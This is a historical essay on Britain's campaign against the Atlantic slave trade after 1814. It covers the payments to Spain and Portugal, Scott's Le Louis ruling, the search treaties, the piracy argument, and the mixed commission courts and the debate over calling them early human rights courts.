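The £400,000 covered both the Spanish ships that Britain had already captured and the losses that Spaniards would suffer from abolition. Burroughs put the number of captives aboard the seized ships at 5,000. At £75 each they come to £375,000, which leaves £25,000 for giving up the trade. Marryat, the West India merchants' spokesman, valued them at about the same rate, 350 dollars each, and thought the owners could have won much more than £400,000 if they had pressed their claims. Both men were defending the treaty and had a reason to make the claims look large, but Castlereagh agreed that the sum went "very little if at all" beyond what justice required. If they were right, most of the money was compensation Britain already owed rather than a price for Spain's consent.

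Some members still thought the price too high. Sir Gilbert Heathcote said that the money could give £50 each to 8,000 people in Britain, and that the interest would add £20,000 a year to public spending. Wilberforce answered that the cost came to twopence-halfpenny a head. That figure implies a population of about 38 million, nearly double that of the United Kingdom, so he must have counted much of the empire. He argued more soundly that a single naval expedition would cost more than the treaty. The Commons approved the payment by 56 votes to 4, eleven days before it was due.

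Castlereagh said that merchants in Havana had offered the Spanish government about £2 million for permission to continue the trade, five times the £400,000 that Britain was paying. He and his supporters took this as proof that Spain had not acted from greed alone. Another member, Gordon, did not believe that the merchants had so much money, and pointed out that Spain could take Britain's payment and then collect from the merchants anyway. The figure was probably exaggerated, but even half of it would mean that the trade was worth far more to Cuba than Britain was paying to end it.

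### Why a much larger offer to France failed

Britain had been willing to pay France far more than it paid Spain or Portugal. Alamino puts the offer of autumn 1814, which Talleyrand ignored, at £3 million or the island of Trinidad. The £3 million was ten times the cash Portugal received and seven and a half times what Spain finally accepted. France had almost no slave trade left to give up in 1814, but Britain wanted French abolition partly because it hoped Spain and Portugal would follow.

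| State and date | Inducement | What Britain wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, autumn 1814 | £3 million or Trinidad | Immediate abolition | Ignored |
| Spain, 1814 | £850,000 and a loan of ten million dollars | Immediate abolition | Refused |
| Portugal, January 1815 | £300,000 and the rest of a £600,000 loan | Abolition within five years | A ban north of the equator, with no date for the rest |
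| France, February 1815 | Money for Murat to leave the throne of Naples | Immediate abolition | Napoleon's return cut the talks short |
| Spain, September 1817 | £400,000 | A ban north of the equator and a final date | Agreed, with full abolition in 1820 |

Money was poorly suited to overcoming the French objection. Portugal and Spain could put a price on seized ships and lost labour, but French ministers feared national disgrace, and taking £3 million for abolition would hardly have looked better than accepting it as a peace term. The Naples offer came closer to addressing this fear because it concerned the honour of the Bourbon family. Louis XVIII gave way after Waterloo without payment.

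France's change of position then lowered the price of Spain's consent. Royle notes that Talleyrand had already offered to help Castlereagh press Spain, and that French abolition left Spain more isolated. If Britain had paid France £3 million in 1814, Spain might well have held out for a similar sum.

### How a bought ban goes wrong

The Spanish deadline gave Cuban planters a reason to buy more enslaved people before the trade became illegal, the same problem Wilberforce had warned about in the French treaty of 1814. A ship that left Havana for the African coast south of the equator on 29 May 1820 could still finish its voyage lawfully in October.

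The negotiators could have limited the rush by capping the total number of captives or ships. Spain's passports for the legal trade allowed only five captives for every two tons of shipping, but the treaty set no limit on how many passports the king could sign. A British captain who found a ship carrying more people than its passport allowed could not detain it for that, only report the owner to a Spanish court. The tonnage rule may have eased the crowding on some ships, but it did not reduce the trade.

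A geographical line created a different problem, because a British officer could not tell by looking at captives where they had been bought. A Spanish captain with a passport for the south might load instead at Bonny, about 300 miles north of the equator. If a British cruiser stopped him before he crossed the line, he had to prove that his voyage was legal. He could show his passport and claim that he had steered north to find a fair wind, an excuse that the treaty accepted if he could support it. Once he was south of the line, a warship could detain him only if it had begun the chase north of the equator, and its captain then had to prove where the captives came from. Slave-ship captains therefore had good reason to obtain forged papers and coach their crews.

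Castlereagh told the Commons that the legal and illegal trades had until then been "so mixed up that the one gave ample protection to the other", and that the treaty now separated them. The treaty separated them on the map, but at sea the legal southern trade still gave cover to the illegal northern one, until 1820 in Spain's case and for as long as the southern trade stayed lawful in Portugal's. Sousa notes that Spanish and Brazilian traders later took advantage of this by continuing under the Portuguese flag after their own countries had banned the trade.

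Enforcement was the hardest thing to buy. Britain paid the Spanish crown, but the losses fell on planters and merchants in Cuba, who saw none of the money unless the king chose to pass it on. If the trade was worth anything like £2 million to them, they could afford to bribe the local officials on whom the ban depended. Sir Oswald Mosley feared that Spain would spend the money on its war against the rebels in South America, and that Britain would be helping to subdue them in order to free Africans. His fear looks reasonable, since Spain acquired eight warships from Russia in 1817, though this does not show that British money paid for them.

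Britain also paid too early to use the money as leverage. Spain received its £400,000 twenty-seven months before the full ban began. Portugal's debt relief took effect when it published the ratified treaty, and the instalments of its £300,000 also depended on ratification. Britain could have withheld part of each sum until the colonies stopped landing captives, but neither Spain nor Portugal would have readily accepted that, and nobody in London had a reliable way to count the landings.

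Sir James Mackintosh, a lawyer and reformer who supported the treaty, answered that it "left nothing to the faith of the Spanish government", because British warships could now search Spanish ships and bring them before joint courts. Castlereagh agreed, saying he valued those clauses far above Spain's formal consent to abolition. They were probably the best thing Britain got for its money. But warships could catch slavers only at sea, and Spain was still responsible for policing the Cuban shore. The courts should also have opened within a year of ratification, yet in February 1819 Castlereagh could only promise, in an exchange recorded in Hansard, that they would be at work "at a very early period". Wilberforce replied that every day's delay signed the death warrant of hundreds of people, and this time he blamed the slowness in sending out the commissioners.

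Gordon thought Britain should pay even if Spain cheated, because payment "would put us in the right" and strengthen any later claim against Spain. Britain later used similar broken promises to justify force against Portuguese slavers. Mosley thought such a claim had limits, because if Spain's colonies became independent, Britain would probably have to pay their new governments as well. Cuba stayed Spanish, but Brazil broke away from Portugal in 1822, and Britain had to negotiate a new slave-trade treaty with it in 1826.

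## Obtaining the right to search another state's ships

The search clauses, which Castlereagh valued most in the Spanish treaty, filled a gap in the Vienna declaration. The declaration condemned the slave trade but left each merchant ship answerable only to its flag state, so in peacetime a British captain who met a French or Spanish slaver off Africa had no legal grounds to board it.

### The wartime cases

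The navy had more freedom to stop ships while Britain was still fighting Napoleon. A state at war could stop a neutral merchant ship to check that it really was neutral and carried no contraband (goods that would help the enemy fight). If the officers found something wrong, they took the ship to a prize court in their own country or its colonies, where a judge decided whether the capture was lawful. In *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, a legal history of Britain's slave-trade treaty with Brazil, Brito (2023) explains that the trial protected neutral owners from plunder.

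After 1807 the navy used this power to look for British slavers hiding under foreign flags. British judges also condemned ships that really were foreign. The first important case was the Amedie, an American ship that the navy captured in 1807 while she was carrying captives to Cuba, then an enemy colony. A court at Tortola in the Virgin Islands condemned her, and in 1810 the Lords of Appeal in Prize Causes upheld the decision. They reasoned that Parliament had abolished the trade as contrary to justice and humanity, so a British court should presume that it was illegal. An owner who wanted his ship and captives back had to prove that his own country allowed the trade. The owner of the Amedie could not do so because the United States had banned it.

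The Fortuna was flying Portuguese colours when the British navy captured her in 1810, but she belonged to an American, so Sir William Scott condemned her in 1811. A court in Sierra Leone had also condemned the Diana, a Swedish ship captured in 1810, but Scott returned her in 1813 because her owner showed that the Swedish government had issued a passport for the voyage. He said the Lords of Appeal "did not mean to set themselves up as legislators for the whole world".

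The rule in these cases therefore applied to slavers from foreign countries that had already banned the trade. Slavers from other countries were exempt only if the owner could show his papers.

Many captured ships went before the vice-admiralty court at Freetown, Sierra Leone, where Robert Thorpe was chief judge. Helfman (2006), in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*, argues that Thorpe tried to make Britain the enforcer of a nearly universal ban, and that his judgments and the navy's captures forced the slaving powers to negotiate. The payments to Spain and Portugal support her claim about negotiation, since both were partly compensation for seized ships. She also credits this pressure with making the slaving powers abandon the trade, but that goes too far for Portugal, which in 1817 still would not name a date for ending it.

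### Le Louis

Le Louis, the French slaver that Scott returned to her owners in December 1817, had left Martinique on 30 January 1816, seven months after Waterloo. On 11 March the British cutter Queen Charlotte caught her south of Cape Mesurado, on the coast of what is now Liberia. The French crew fought back, killing eight British sailors and wounding twelve. The High Court of Admiralty's report of the case, *Le Louis*, records the signs of slaving: irons that were not on the cargo list, a large stock of water and beans, and extra platforms. No captives had yet come aboard, but two witnesses said that she was about to take on twelve.

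The court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to Scott. The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the trade, citing Talleyrand's statement of July 1815. They also argued that a court should not help criminals recover their property, least of all men whose hands were "stained with blood".

Scott began with the conduct of the British rather than with these arguments about the slavers. He reasoned that if the cutter had no right to stop and search the ship, it had no right to seize her either, and there was nothing for a court to try, even if the ship was guilty.

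Scott rested his answer on two principles. All states were equal and independent, and all had an equal right to sail without interruption on the parts of the sea that no one owned. He recognized exceptions for war, because a state fighting for its survival had to be able to stop supplies from reaching its enemy, and for pirates, because they were at war with everyone. Britain was at peace with France, and Scott did not think slavers were pirates, so Britain could gain the right to search French ships only by treaty.

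Scott accepted that universal abolition would be hard to achieve without the agreement of all the maritime states, but he wrote that this difficulty "will not legalise measures that are otherwise illegal". According to Brito, Scott worried that other countries might treat British searches as acts of aggression, and that a new exception to the freedom of the seas might lead to more. Britain had good reason to fear both, because its prosperity depended on merchant ships that other navies might then claim a right to stop.

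Historians disagree about whether Scott had changed his mind. Van Niekerk, whom Brito discusses, contrasts the judgment with the Amedie and the Fortuna and sees British judges reconsidering their earlier view. Brito thinks that Scott applied the same approach to a different situation, since the earlier captures had relied on rights that ended with the war. Her reading seems better. The Diana had already shown that Scott would not impose British law on foreigners, and in 1816 the King's Advocate, the government's own lawyer in such matters, had said that the right of visit was over. (This did not stop the King's Advocate from defending the capture in court the following year.)

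In February 1819, according to Hurst, the British warship Redwing stopped the French ship Sylph, which was carrying some 380 captives from Bonny to Guadeloupe. Because of the ruling, Castlereagh had to return the Sylph, reprimand the Redwing's captain and promise reparations. When he used the incident to ask France for a search agreement, the French premier replied that a French warship had just caught a British slaver.

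### A search right for every maritime power

Since 1816 Castlereagh had wanted a league of maritime states that would, as Hurst describes it, place their merchant shipping under the authority of the British navy. In May 1816 he told the British ambassador in St Petersburg to link the plan with action against the Barbary corsairs, whose enslavement of Europeans angered governments that cared much less about Africans. In December he tried to interest John Quincy Adams, the American minister in London, by telling him that slave ships were fitting out in the southern United States. This only annoyed Adams, whose country had recently fought a war with Britain, partly because British warships had stopped American ships and taken sailors off them.

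The plan would probably have worked if every country had joined, but it required other countries to trust the world's strongest navy to search their ships. Over the next six years, British ministers took versions of the plan to three international meetings.

Castlereagh met the ambassadors of Austria, France, Prussia and Russia in London on 4 December 1817 and proposed ending the trade by 1820, with a limited right of search. The French ambassador, the Marquis d'Osmond, answered that they could do nothing without Portugal. Castlereagh invited Palmella, who accepted, but several more meetings in February 1818 produced no agreement.

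At Aix-la-Chapelle on 24 October 1818, Castlereagh asked the powers to press Portugal to stop slave trading by 30 May 1820, the date Spain had accepted, and to adopt the search system Britain had already agreed with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands. Russia, Austria and Prussia rejected the search proposal. The allies had just agreed to end their military occupation of France and admit it to their alliance as an equal. The Duc de Richelieu, the French premier, objected that if France now let British officers search its ships, the French public would think it had done so to get the troops out.

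Tsar Alexander proposed a more ambitious plan for an international naval force off the African coast, with its own courts, a headquarters in Africa and a council representing all the "civilised" states. He thought governments might let this "neutral institution" search their ships because it would belong to none of them. Thomas Clarkson, a private lobbyist at the congress, had already persuaded him that the powers should treat the trade as piracy once Portugal had given it up. Brito also mentions a French idea for an international police force, and reads both proposals as responses to the fear that one country would do most of the searching and judging.

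The Russian scheme dealt with the main objection to Castlereagh's plan, which was that Britain would do most of the searching under any equal right of search. Castlereagh made two good objections to the scheme, that the force would not start work until Portugal had abolished the trade, at some unknown date, and that the United States would never accept it. His complaint that the force would answer to no government was weaker, since he had just agreed with three countries to set up courts whose judgments no government could appeal. Hurst thinks Castlereagh's real reason was that the scheme threatened British control of the seas. Hurst is probably right, though it is doubtful that anyone would have paid for the ships. The congress settled for a letter asking King John VI of Portugal to stop the trade, which he ignored.

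By the Congress of Verona in 1822, according to Brito, Britain's strategy was to have each state declare the slave trade piracy. In a memorandum (*Verona V 1*), Britain reminded the powers of what they had signed in 1815 and pointed out that seven of the eight had since passed laws against the trade. This was true, but French slavers were still sailing, which showed how little such laws could do alone. The congress issued another condemnation.

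Russia and France accepted in principle that somebody should police the slave trade, but they objected to Britain doing it, and Britain would not accept a force it did not control.

### Calling the trade piracy

Treating slave trading as piracy offered a way around the need for other states' consent. A pirate could not claim the protection of any flag, so any country's warship could stop him in peacetime. If slavers were pirates, the navy would need no search treaties, special instructions or joint courts.

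In Le Louis, the Crown's lawyers had tried a version of the argument that slave traders were pirates, charging the crew with having "piratically" killed the British sailors. Scott rejected it, explaining that a pirate renounced every country and attacked ships and coasts indiscriminately. A slaver bought his captives from African sellers whose rulers permitted the sale, and usually carried them for customers whose governments also allowed it. Scott regretted the trade but did not think it threatened other countries' shipping. He added that no lawyer would dare to support a charge of piracy merely by proving that a man had traded in slaves.

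Other judges defined piracy in much the same way. In 1820, in *United States v. Smith*, the American Supreme Court quoted an earlier English judge who had called piracy "only a sea term for robbery". Under that definition, whether a slaver was a pirate depended on whether the law regarded his captives as people robbed of their freedom or as goods he had bought. Most governments in 1817 still treated them as goods.

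A government could declare the slave trade piracy in its own law, but this gave it power only over its own subjects. Britain could hang British slavers as pirates, but it could not treat a Portuguese slaver as one unless Portugal agreed, which meant another negotiation with a reluctant state. In February 1823 the American House of Representatives voted almost unanimously to ask for action of this kind, and a committee report in U.S. Reports describes the convention that American and British negotiators signed in March 1824. The convention denounced the slave trade as piracy "under the laws of both countries". Two states could agree in this way to punish their own people as pirates, but they could not make the label binding on a third.

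Britain signed its search treaties with Portugal and Spain in July and September 1817, months before Scott's ruling in December, and it was still promoting the link between slaving and piracy at Verona five years later. The ruling confirmed a policy that Castlereagh had already begun. The research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies simplifies this order of events when it suggests that the ruling made the British government drop the piracy link and turn to detailed treaties.

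Some later treaties, including the 1841 treaty between Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia, labelled the slave trade piracy. Brito finds that the label did not replace the right of search in any of them. The main exception she identifies in practice is Brazil, where the label became important after the search provisions expired in 1845.

### The full search treaty with Portugal

With no general agreement and no help from the law of piracy, Britain negotiated with one government at a time. The convention that Castlereagh and Palmella signed in London on 28 July 1817 became the model. It was the first to combine search, capture and trial before a joint court, and so the first full search treaty. Brito calls the combination the "triple formula" and traces it to the wartime practice of visiting a ship, seizing her and taking her before a prize court. The text in *Treaty concerning the slave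 trade* sets out how it would work:

1. Each government gave selected warships a signed copy of special instructions, in English and Portuguese. No other ship could carry out searches, and neither government could change the instructions without the other.
2. An officer with these instructions could stop a British or Portuguese merchant ship if he had reasonable grounds to suspect that she was carrying illegally acquired slaves.
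3. He could detain her only if he actually found captives aboard, and only if they were there for sale. On a Portuguese ship, they also had to come from the part of the coast where Portugal had banned the trade.
4. He then took her to one of two mixed commissions, one on the African coast and one in Brazil, with equal numbers of British and Portuguese members.
5. If the detention was unjustified, the government whose warship had made it paid for the owner's losses.

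Castlereagh and Palmella described the search clause as "entirely reciprocal", but in one respect Portugal had the wider power. All British slaving was illegal, so a Portuguese warship could detain a British slaver wherever it found captives aboard, while a British warship that met a Portuguese slaver had to consider where the captives came from and where they were going.

Britain and Portugal held the right of search equally, but in practice it was worth little to Portugal and was used almost entirely by Britain. British subjects who still traded in slaves rarely sailed under the British flag, and Portugal had no strong reason to spend money hunting them. Portugal also had many slavers of its own and little interest in catching them, while Britain had a large navy and few slavers to protect.

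The text was not entirely equal either. Portugal had to pass a law within two months of ratification to punish illegal slavers, and had to bring its legislation as close as possible to Britain's. Britain promised no matching reform, but it agreed to compensate owners for wrongful captures made since June 1814, once a separate commission in London had judged their claims.

Portugal did get some protection. The country that did most of the searching also ran most of the risk of paying damages, so its captains would hesitate to seize a ship on weak evidence. Portuguese judges would sit on both courts. The most important protection was the rule that a ship could be seized only if captives were aboard, because it let an empty slaver wait off the coast in full view of a warship.

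Under that rule, if Le Louis had been Portuguese and the convention already in force, the Queen Charlotte could have searched her but would have had to let her go. Le Louis carried irons and provisions, and a purchase of twelve people had been agreed, but none of them had come aboard.

### How the Dutch narrowed it

The Netherlands signed a similar treaty on 4 May 1818, after three months of negotiation. Its subjects could no longer trade in slaves anywhere, north or south of the equator. But the Dutch government was careful about where and how the British could search. The *Treaty concerning the slave trade* barred both navies from searching in the Mediterranean or in European waters outside it, roughly north of the latitude of southern Portugal and east of the Azores. Each could use at most twelve ships for searches unless the other agreed to more, and had to send the other a list of the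 ships' names, armament and commanders. An officer who wanted to search a merchant ship in a naval convoy had to go through the convoy's commander.

The limits applied to both sides, but the cap of twelve ships mattered only to a navy that might want to send more. Excluding European waters kept British officers away from ordinary Dutch trade at home, which had nothing to do with slaves. These sensible restrictions probably made the treaty easier to accept, although the Dutch were disappointed to receive no money.

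The instructions allowed only an officer of at least lieutenant's rank to lead a search, and he had to conduct it "in the mildest Manner". If he detained a ship, he had to leave the cargo, the captain and some of the crew aboard, and record the ship's condition and the number of captives.

The captives were normally to stay aboard until the ship reached the court. The stated reason was that this would make it easier to compensate the owners if the judges found the capture unlawful. Until the court ruled, the instructions treated the captives largely as property that might have to be returned. Officers could land captives earlier if their health or the length of the voyage made it urgent, but they did so on their own responsibility and had to certify the need.

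### The treaties that followed

Other governments accepted this system to different degrees. Brito counts another 45 treaties between 1817 and 1845, with at least 31 parties. Based on her account, the treaties can be roughly divided into five kinds, some of which began before 1817 or continued after 1845.

| Kind of treaty | What it allowed | Who tried captured ships | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
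| Promise only | Nothing at sea | Nobody | Portugal 1810, Sweden 1813, United States 1814 |
| Full search treaty | Either navy could search and seize the other's slavers | Mixed commissions | Portugal 1817 and 1842, Spain 1817 and 1835, Netherlands 1818, Brazil 1826, Chile, Uruguay and the Argentine Confederation 1839, Bolivia 1840, Ecuador 1841, United States 1862 |
| Limited search treaty | Mutual search in agreed zones | Each country's own courts | France 1831 and 1833, then Denmark, Sardinia, Tuscany, the Two Sicilies, Haiti and the Hanseatic cities; Austria, Prussia and Russia 1841 |
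| Joint cruising | Both navies patrolled, without full mutual search | Each country's own courts | United States 1842, France 1845 |
| Treaties with African rulers | Rulers agreed to forbid the export of slaves | No joint court | Seven by 1845 |

The limited search treaties met the objection that foreigners should not judge a country's ships. France had refused a search right for years, and in 1831 it accepted one only in certain waters and with captured ships tried at home. Under the French convention (*Treaty France*), each warship needed special authority from both governments. The officer had to show his orders to the merchant captain before searching. If he found nothing wrong, he had to record in the ship's log that he had acted only under those orders. This prevented the search from becoming a precedent for searching French ships generally.

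Some of the full search treaties in the table were weaker than they look. Chile, the Argentine Confederation, Uruguay, Bolivia and Ecuador refused to have mixed commissions on their territory and appointed no judges to those in Sierra Leone, so they had little part in the joint courts. The American treaty of 1862 limited searches to a particular area, and its courts never heard a case.

Brito assigns thirteen of the 45 treaties to the new American states, but these involved only ten states. One was between France and Haiti, without Britain, and two were supplements to earlier agreements with Chile and Texas. Several of the ten states, including Brazil, had to sign new treaties because they had left an empire that was already bound.

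## Trying captured ships and closing loopholes

In 1833 a British warship stopped the Maria da Gloria, which was carrying more than 400 captives, off Brazil. The search treaties required the captor to take such a ship to one of the mixed commissions. The case went wrong at nearly every stage, so it is useful for showing how these courts worked.

### The voyage of the Maria da Gloria

A young lieutenant named Joseph Denman commanded the prize crew that the navy put aboard to sail her to port. He took her first to Rio de Janeiro, where Britain and Brazil shared a court. Its judges had to settle the ship's nationality before anything else. If she was Brazilian, they could easily condemn her, because a Brazilian ship caught at sea with captives aboard had no defence. They decided that she was Portuguese and therefore outside their jurisdiction.

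The captives stayed aboard while the judges decided this. The authorities in Rio and Havana generally refused to let captives land during a trial because they thought freed Africans were a danger to public order. Denman then had to sail the ship back across the Atlantic to the British-Portuguese court at Freetown in Sierra Leone. According to an article in Boston Review, 78 of the roughly 400 captives died on that crossing. Denman later told Parliament that in four months aboard he had "witnessed the most dreadful sufferings that human beings can endure".

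In *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez reconstructs the procedure from the commissions' records. The captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture. The registrar, who administered the court, asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions about who owned the vessel, where she had sailed, how the navy had caught her and whether anyone had destroyed any papers. The judges did not usually attend the questioning. They read the registrar's file and heard arguments from each side's proctor, a representative who was not always a lawyer.

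The treaties ordinarily allowed twenty days for a judgment. Some cases took a few days and others several months, and captives kept dying while they waited. Ten ships came before the British-Portuguese court at Freetown in the second half of 1838, and between two and thirty-one people had died on each. The Freetown judges could often persuade the governor to let captives land early. At Havana and Rio, the British eventually moored ships in the harbour to house the captives.

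The Freetown court had jurisdiction over the Maria da Gloria, but a warship had caught her south of the equator, where the Portuguese treaty still allowed the slave trade. The judges returned her to her owner with the surviving captives, and she sailed for Brazil again. Portugal had left its seats on the court empty, so British officials alone made the decision. They wrote to London, "As men, our feelings have been greatly distressed."

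Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, thought the court in Rio had made the mistake. The owner was a merchant living there, and Palmerston held that the law of nations determined a merchant's nationality by where he lived and did business, not where he was born. Under that rule the ship was Brazilian and the Rio judges should have condemned her. Brazil had accepted the rule by November 1835, too late to help the people on the ship. The owner, meanwhile, was claiming damages from the captor.

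### Two judges and a lottery

Each government appointed a judge and an arbitrator to each court. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of the two arbitrators, who cast the deciding vote. No one could appeal the courts' rulings.

According to Martinez, the British-Brazilian court at Freetown heard 109 cases, and a Brazilian judge took part in only 28. The two judges agreed in 18 of them. In the other ten, the British judge voted to condemn and the Brazilian to acquit. The arbitrator, chosen by lot, sided with his countryman every time, so the draw decided the case. British officials decided the remaining 81 cases alone. Tropical disease killed many commissioners, and Britain replaced its dead promptly while other governments often did not. A Brazilian shipowner with a doubtful case would have had an even chance if the judges split, but his government usually left the Brazilian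 seat empty.

None of the judges was independent in the modern sense. The Foreign Office told British commissioners when it thought they had misread the law, and once ordered them to write in black ink. Foreign judges also took instructions from their governments. Some behaved honestly, and Brazil removed one judge when Britain complained that he was associating with slave traders. But the Portuguese judges at Luanda in Angola in 1844–45 were notorious for taking part in the trade. For a time, the British judges at Havana seem to have been ineffective rather than corrupt. A critic wrote that one was "too innocent to do harm" and that the other spent all his time studying birds.

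### How many ships and people

The first courts opened in 1819 at Freetown, Havana, Rio and in Suriname. After the Portuguese treaty of 1842, Britain and Portugal added others at Luanda, Cape Town, Boa Vista in the Cape Verde islands and Spanish Town in Jamaica. Freetown heard most of the cases because British patrols concentrated on the West African coast and the colonial government supported the court. The courts in Rio faced open hostility. One man who had represented British captors there quit after someone threatened to have him "waylaid and murdered".

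| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released | People freed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freetown | 484 | 29 | 65,000 |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 10,000 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 3,000 |
| Luanda | 5 | 6 | No separate figure |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | No separate figure |

These figures from Martinez add up to 623 ships, of which the courts condemned about nine in ten. The counts for individual courts are less certain, since she also cites an older tally of 50 cases at Havana and 44 at Rio. Her total of nearly 80,000 people freed is about as many as were shipped in a year and a half at the period's average rate.

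She estimates that between 1830 and 1845 an average of 18.8 percent of known slaving voyages ended in a mixed commission, with a peak of 39 percent for ships that sailed in 1835. She acknowledges that both figures are probably too high. The database of voyages draws partly on court records, so a ship that came to trial was more likely to be recorded than one that landed its captives quietly in Cuba. The mixed commissions' share of cases fell from 1839, when Britain began sending more captured ships to its own vice-admiralty courts.

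### Empty ships

The early treaties protected a slave ship from seizure until it had captives aboard, so captains waited offshore, loaded at the last moment and left quickly. The rule also gave a captain who saw a cruiser coming a reason to get rid of the evidence by putting the captives ashore or, if he could not, throwing them overboard.

Spain agreed in December 1822, and Portugal in March 1823, that a court could condemn a ship if captives had been aboard earlier in the same voyage. Judges then had to work out whether they had been, using the ship's papers, witnesses and objects left on board. They could also use the smell, which lingered in a ship that had carried hundreds of people in chains. Captains could no longer guarantee their acquittal by drowning captives, but a court still could not condemn a ship that had not yet taken any aboard.

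The equipment clause dealt with that by letting a court condemn a ship for her slaving fittings alone. Shackles, planks for an extra deck, or far more food and water than the crew needed could be enough. The British had found much the same signs on Le Louis in 1816. The Netherlands accepted such a clause in 1822–23, but this had little effect because few slavers still used the Dutch flag. Spain held out until 28 June 1835, and more than six months later Spanish officials in Havana had still not received the news.

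Henry Matson, a naval officer who had served off West Africa for nearly the whole period, testified that the trade there fell a great deal after the Spanish clause. Slaving under the Spanish flag did fall noticeably, but slaving under the Portuguese flag rose sharply at the same time, so some of the decline he saw was probably slavers switching flags.

The courts condemned at least 225 ships with no captives aboard. Martinez multiplies this by an average of 400 captives per ship to estimate that 90,000 people might otherwise have crossed the Atlantic on them, though she warns that some may have gone on other ships. Palmerston claimed 190,000 over ten years, including ships condemned in British courts. Neither number is a count of people saved, since the capture of an empty ship could mean a longer wait in chains for people a dealer had already bought. Captain Edward Butterfield, who captured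 forty ships between 1840 and 1842, testified that the captives on the last one had spent fourteen months in sheds on the coast because no slaver could get out past his blockade.

Brazil never ratified an equipment clause. In 1839 the British judges at Rio and Freetown began condemning empty Brazilian ships anyway, interpreting the existing treaty as allowing it. The Brazilian judges objected, and Martinez thinks they probably had the better legal argument. When the two sides disagreed about a ship, the drawing of lots decided whether the clause applied.

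### Resale and prize money

After condemning a ship, the court auctioned her and her remaining cargo. The two governments shared the proceeds. Part of the money paid the court's expenses, and a substantial part of the rest usually went to the captor as prize money. Between 1839 and 1843, one fast and successful British ship earned her commander £2,628 and other crew members more than £2,000.

A slave trader could buy a condemned ship back at an ordinary auction. The ship already had the right hull, and perhaps a crew waiting in the same port. To prevent this, the courts in later years had some condemned ships broken up and the timber and fittings sold in pieces. These were presumably worth less than a working ship, so the practice would have reduced the fund that paid the courts and rewarded the captors.

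The crews were harder to keep out of the trade, since the mixed commissions had no criminal jurisdiction. In 1841 the Freetown commissioners complained that slave-ship crews were "invariably thrown loose on the coast", where they manned the next slavers. The commissioners wanted to hold the men until they could send them home for trial, but Palmerston replied that they had no legal authority to do so. Later agreements provided that authority, but Martinez suspects that their main effect was to encourage crews to claim no nationality.

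### Changing flags

Slave ships often carried two flags and two sets of papers. A captain might hoist the French flag when he saw a British warship. If he saw a French warship, he might hoist the Portuguese flag, because no treaty let the French search Portuguese ships. Even after France granted Britain a limited right of search in 1831, captains could use the flags of states with weaker treaties or none.

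The judges partly solved this problem by applying the rule that Palmerston had used for the Maria da Gloria. They judged a ship's nationality by where its owner lived and where it regularly traded, rather than by its flag. In December 1838 the Freetown court tried the schooner Sirse, which had Portuguese papers and was plainly fitted out for slaving. The court could condemn the ship for its fittings only if it was Spanish, so the judges examined its course of trade and found that it was. The method worked only when the real owner belonged to a country with a stronger treaty, so it did not work against slavers who really were Portuguese. After 1835 their nationality gave them an obvious advantage that they could sell.

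Britain began seizing Portuguese slavers on its own authority in 1839, and in 1842 Portugal accepted an equipment clause. Slavers then used the Portuguese flag less. The American flag remained a problem because for many years American law did not cover ships that were fitted out for slaving but had no captives aboard. Slavers could sail to Africa under the American flag, safe from British search, and switch to another flag once they had captives aboard.

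In 1839 the British took two such ships, the Eagle and the Clara, to New York. The American attorney general concluded that they were really Spanish, so the government refused to try them. The mixed commission at Freetown condemned them instead. In March 1840 British and American naval officers off West Africa agreed that each side would hand over slavers under the other's jurisdiction. The agreement would have closed much of the gap, but the American government disavowed it in 1841.

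Some slavers stopped flying a flag. Any warship could then board them, but the slavers had a better chance of avoiding prosecution at home. The courts could do little beyond condemning captured ships. A flag stopped protecting slavers only when its government signed a strong treaty or policed its own ships, and the United States did not sign such a treaty with Britain until 1862.

### What became of the freed

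When a court condemned a ship, its registrar recorded the captives' names, ages, languages and identifying marks, and gave each captive a certificate of freedom. How much freedom the certificate gave in practice depended on where the court sat.

At Freetown, most freed captives became ordinary labourers in the colony, and the court hired a few as messengers and clerks. Few ever returned home. Martinez judges that they fared about as well as other free Africans there. But that comparison overlooks the Crown's power to bind freed captives to apprenticeships of up to seven years, which the legal historian Michael Lobban points out in *International Criminal Law and the Slave Trade*. Parliament did not confirm until 1853 that those in Sierra Leone were British subjects. Leaving the colony could be dangerous because slave traders still worked along the nearby coast.

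The 13,000 or so people freed at Havana and Rio, about one in six of the total, did much worse. The authorities hired them out as apprentices and kept renewing the terms, and Palmerston called them "virtually slaves". The Brazilian government used many of them itself. Early reports said they were well treated, but complaints eventually became serious enough for Brazil to set up an inquiry.

In Cuba, a woman whom the court had freed went as an apprentice to a family that treated her as a slave and sent her to a sugar plantation. When she learned that her daughter, who was also legally free, might be sold, she hid her with friends, who took the girl to the British consulate. The authorities jailed the mother and the friends for refusing to say where the girl was. The British consul, David Turnbull, eventually obtained certificates of freedom for both mother and daughter.

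Britain later arranged to move some freed people from Cuba to its own colonies, including Jamaica. This took them away from Cuban masters, but it also supplied labour to British islands that wanted it, and critics in Cuba and Brazil said supplying that labour was the purpose.

### Were these the first human rights courts?

Martinez argues that the mixed commissions were the first international human rights courts. They were permanent, had judges from different countries, applied international law and served an openly humanitarian purpose. Earlier joint commissions had settled old claims, such as those left over from the American Revolutionary War, while the mixed commissions could also hear cases that arose after they were set up. She stresses their scale by comparing them with the International Court of Justice, which had heard 136 cases in sixty years when she was writing.

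Her argument has drawn several objections, and Brito calls the resulting book much debated. The law professor Philip Alston questioned whether abolitionists relied much on the idea of rights, noting that a collection of about 400 pages of their pamphlets contained 28 references to "rights" and none to "human rights". Martinez (2013), in *Human Rights and History*, replied that historians have long accepted that rights played some part, and that President Jefferson used the phrase "human rights" when he asked Congress to ban the trade in 1806. She seems right, but this argument is about the campaigners, who did not sit on the courts.

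In *Of Deserts and Promised Lands*, a review of Jenny Martinez's book in The Nation, the historian Samuel Moyn objected that she assumed Britain had acted from pure benevolence, when humanitarian concern was also a pretext for policing the seas. Martinez answers that she never denied the mixture of motives, and that private letters from captains, judges and officials show real revulsion at the trade. A self-interested government can still set up a court that protects people's rights, so Moyn's objection does not settle what kind of courts these were.

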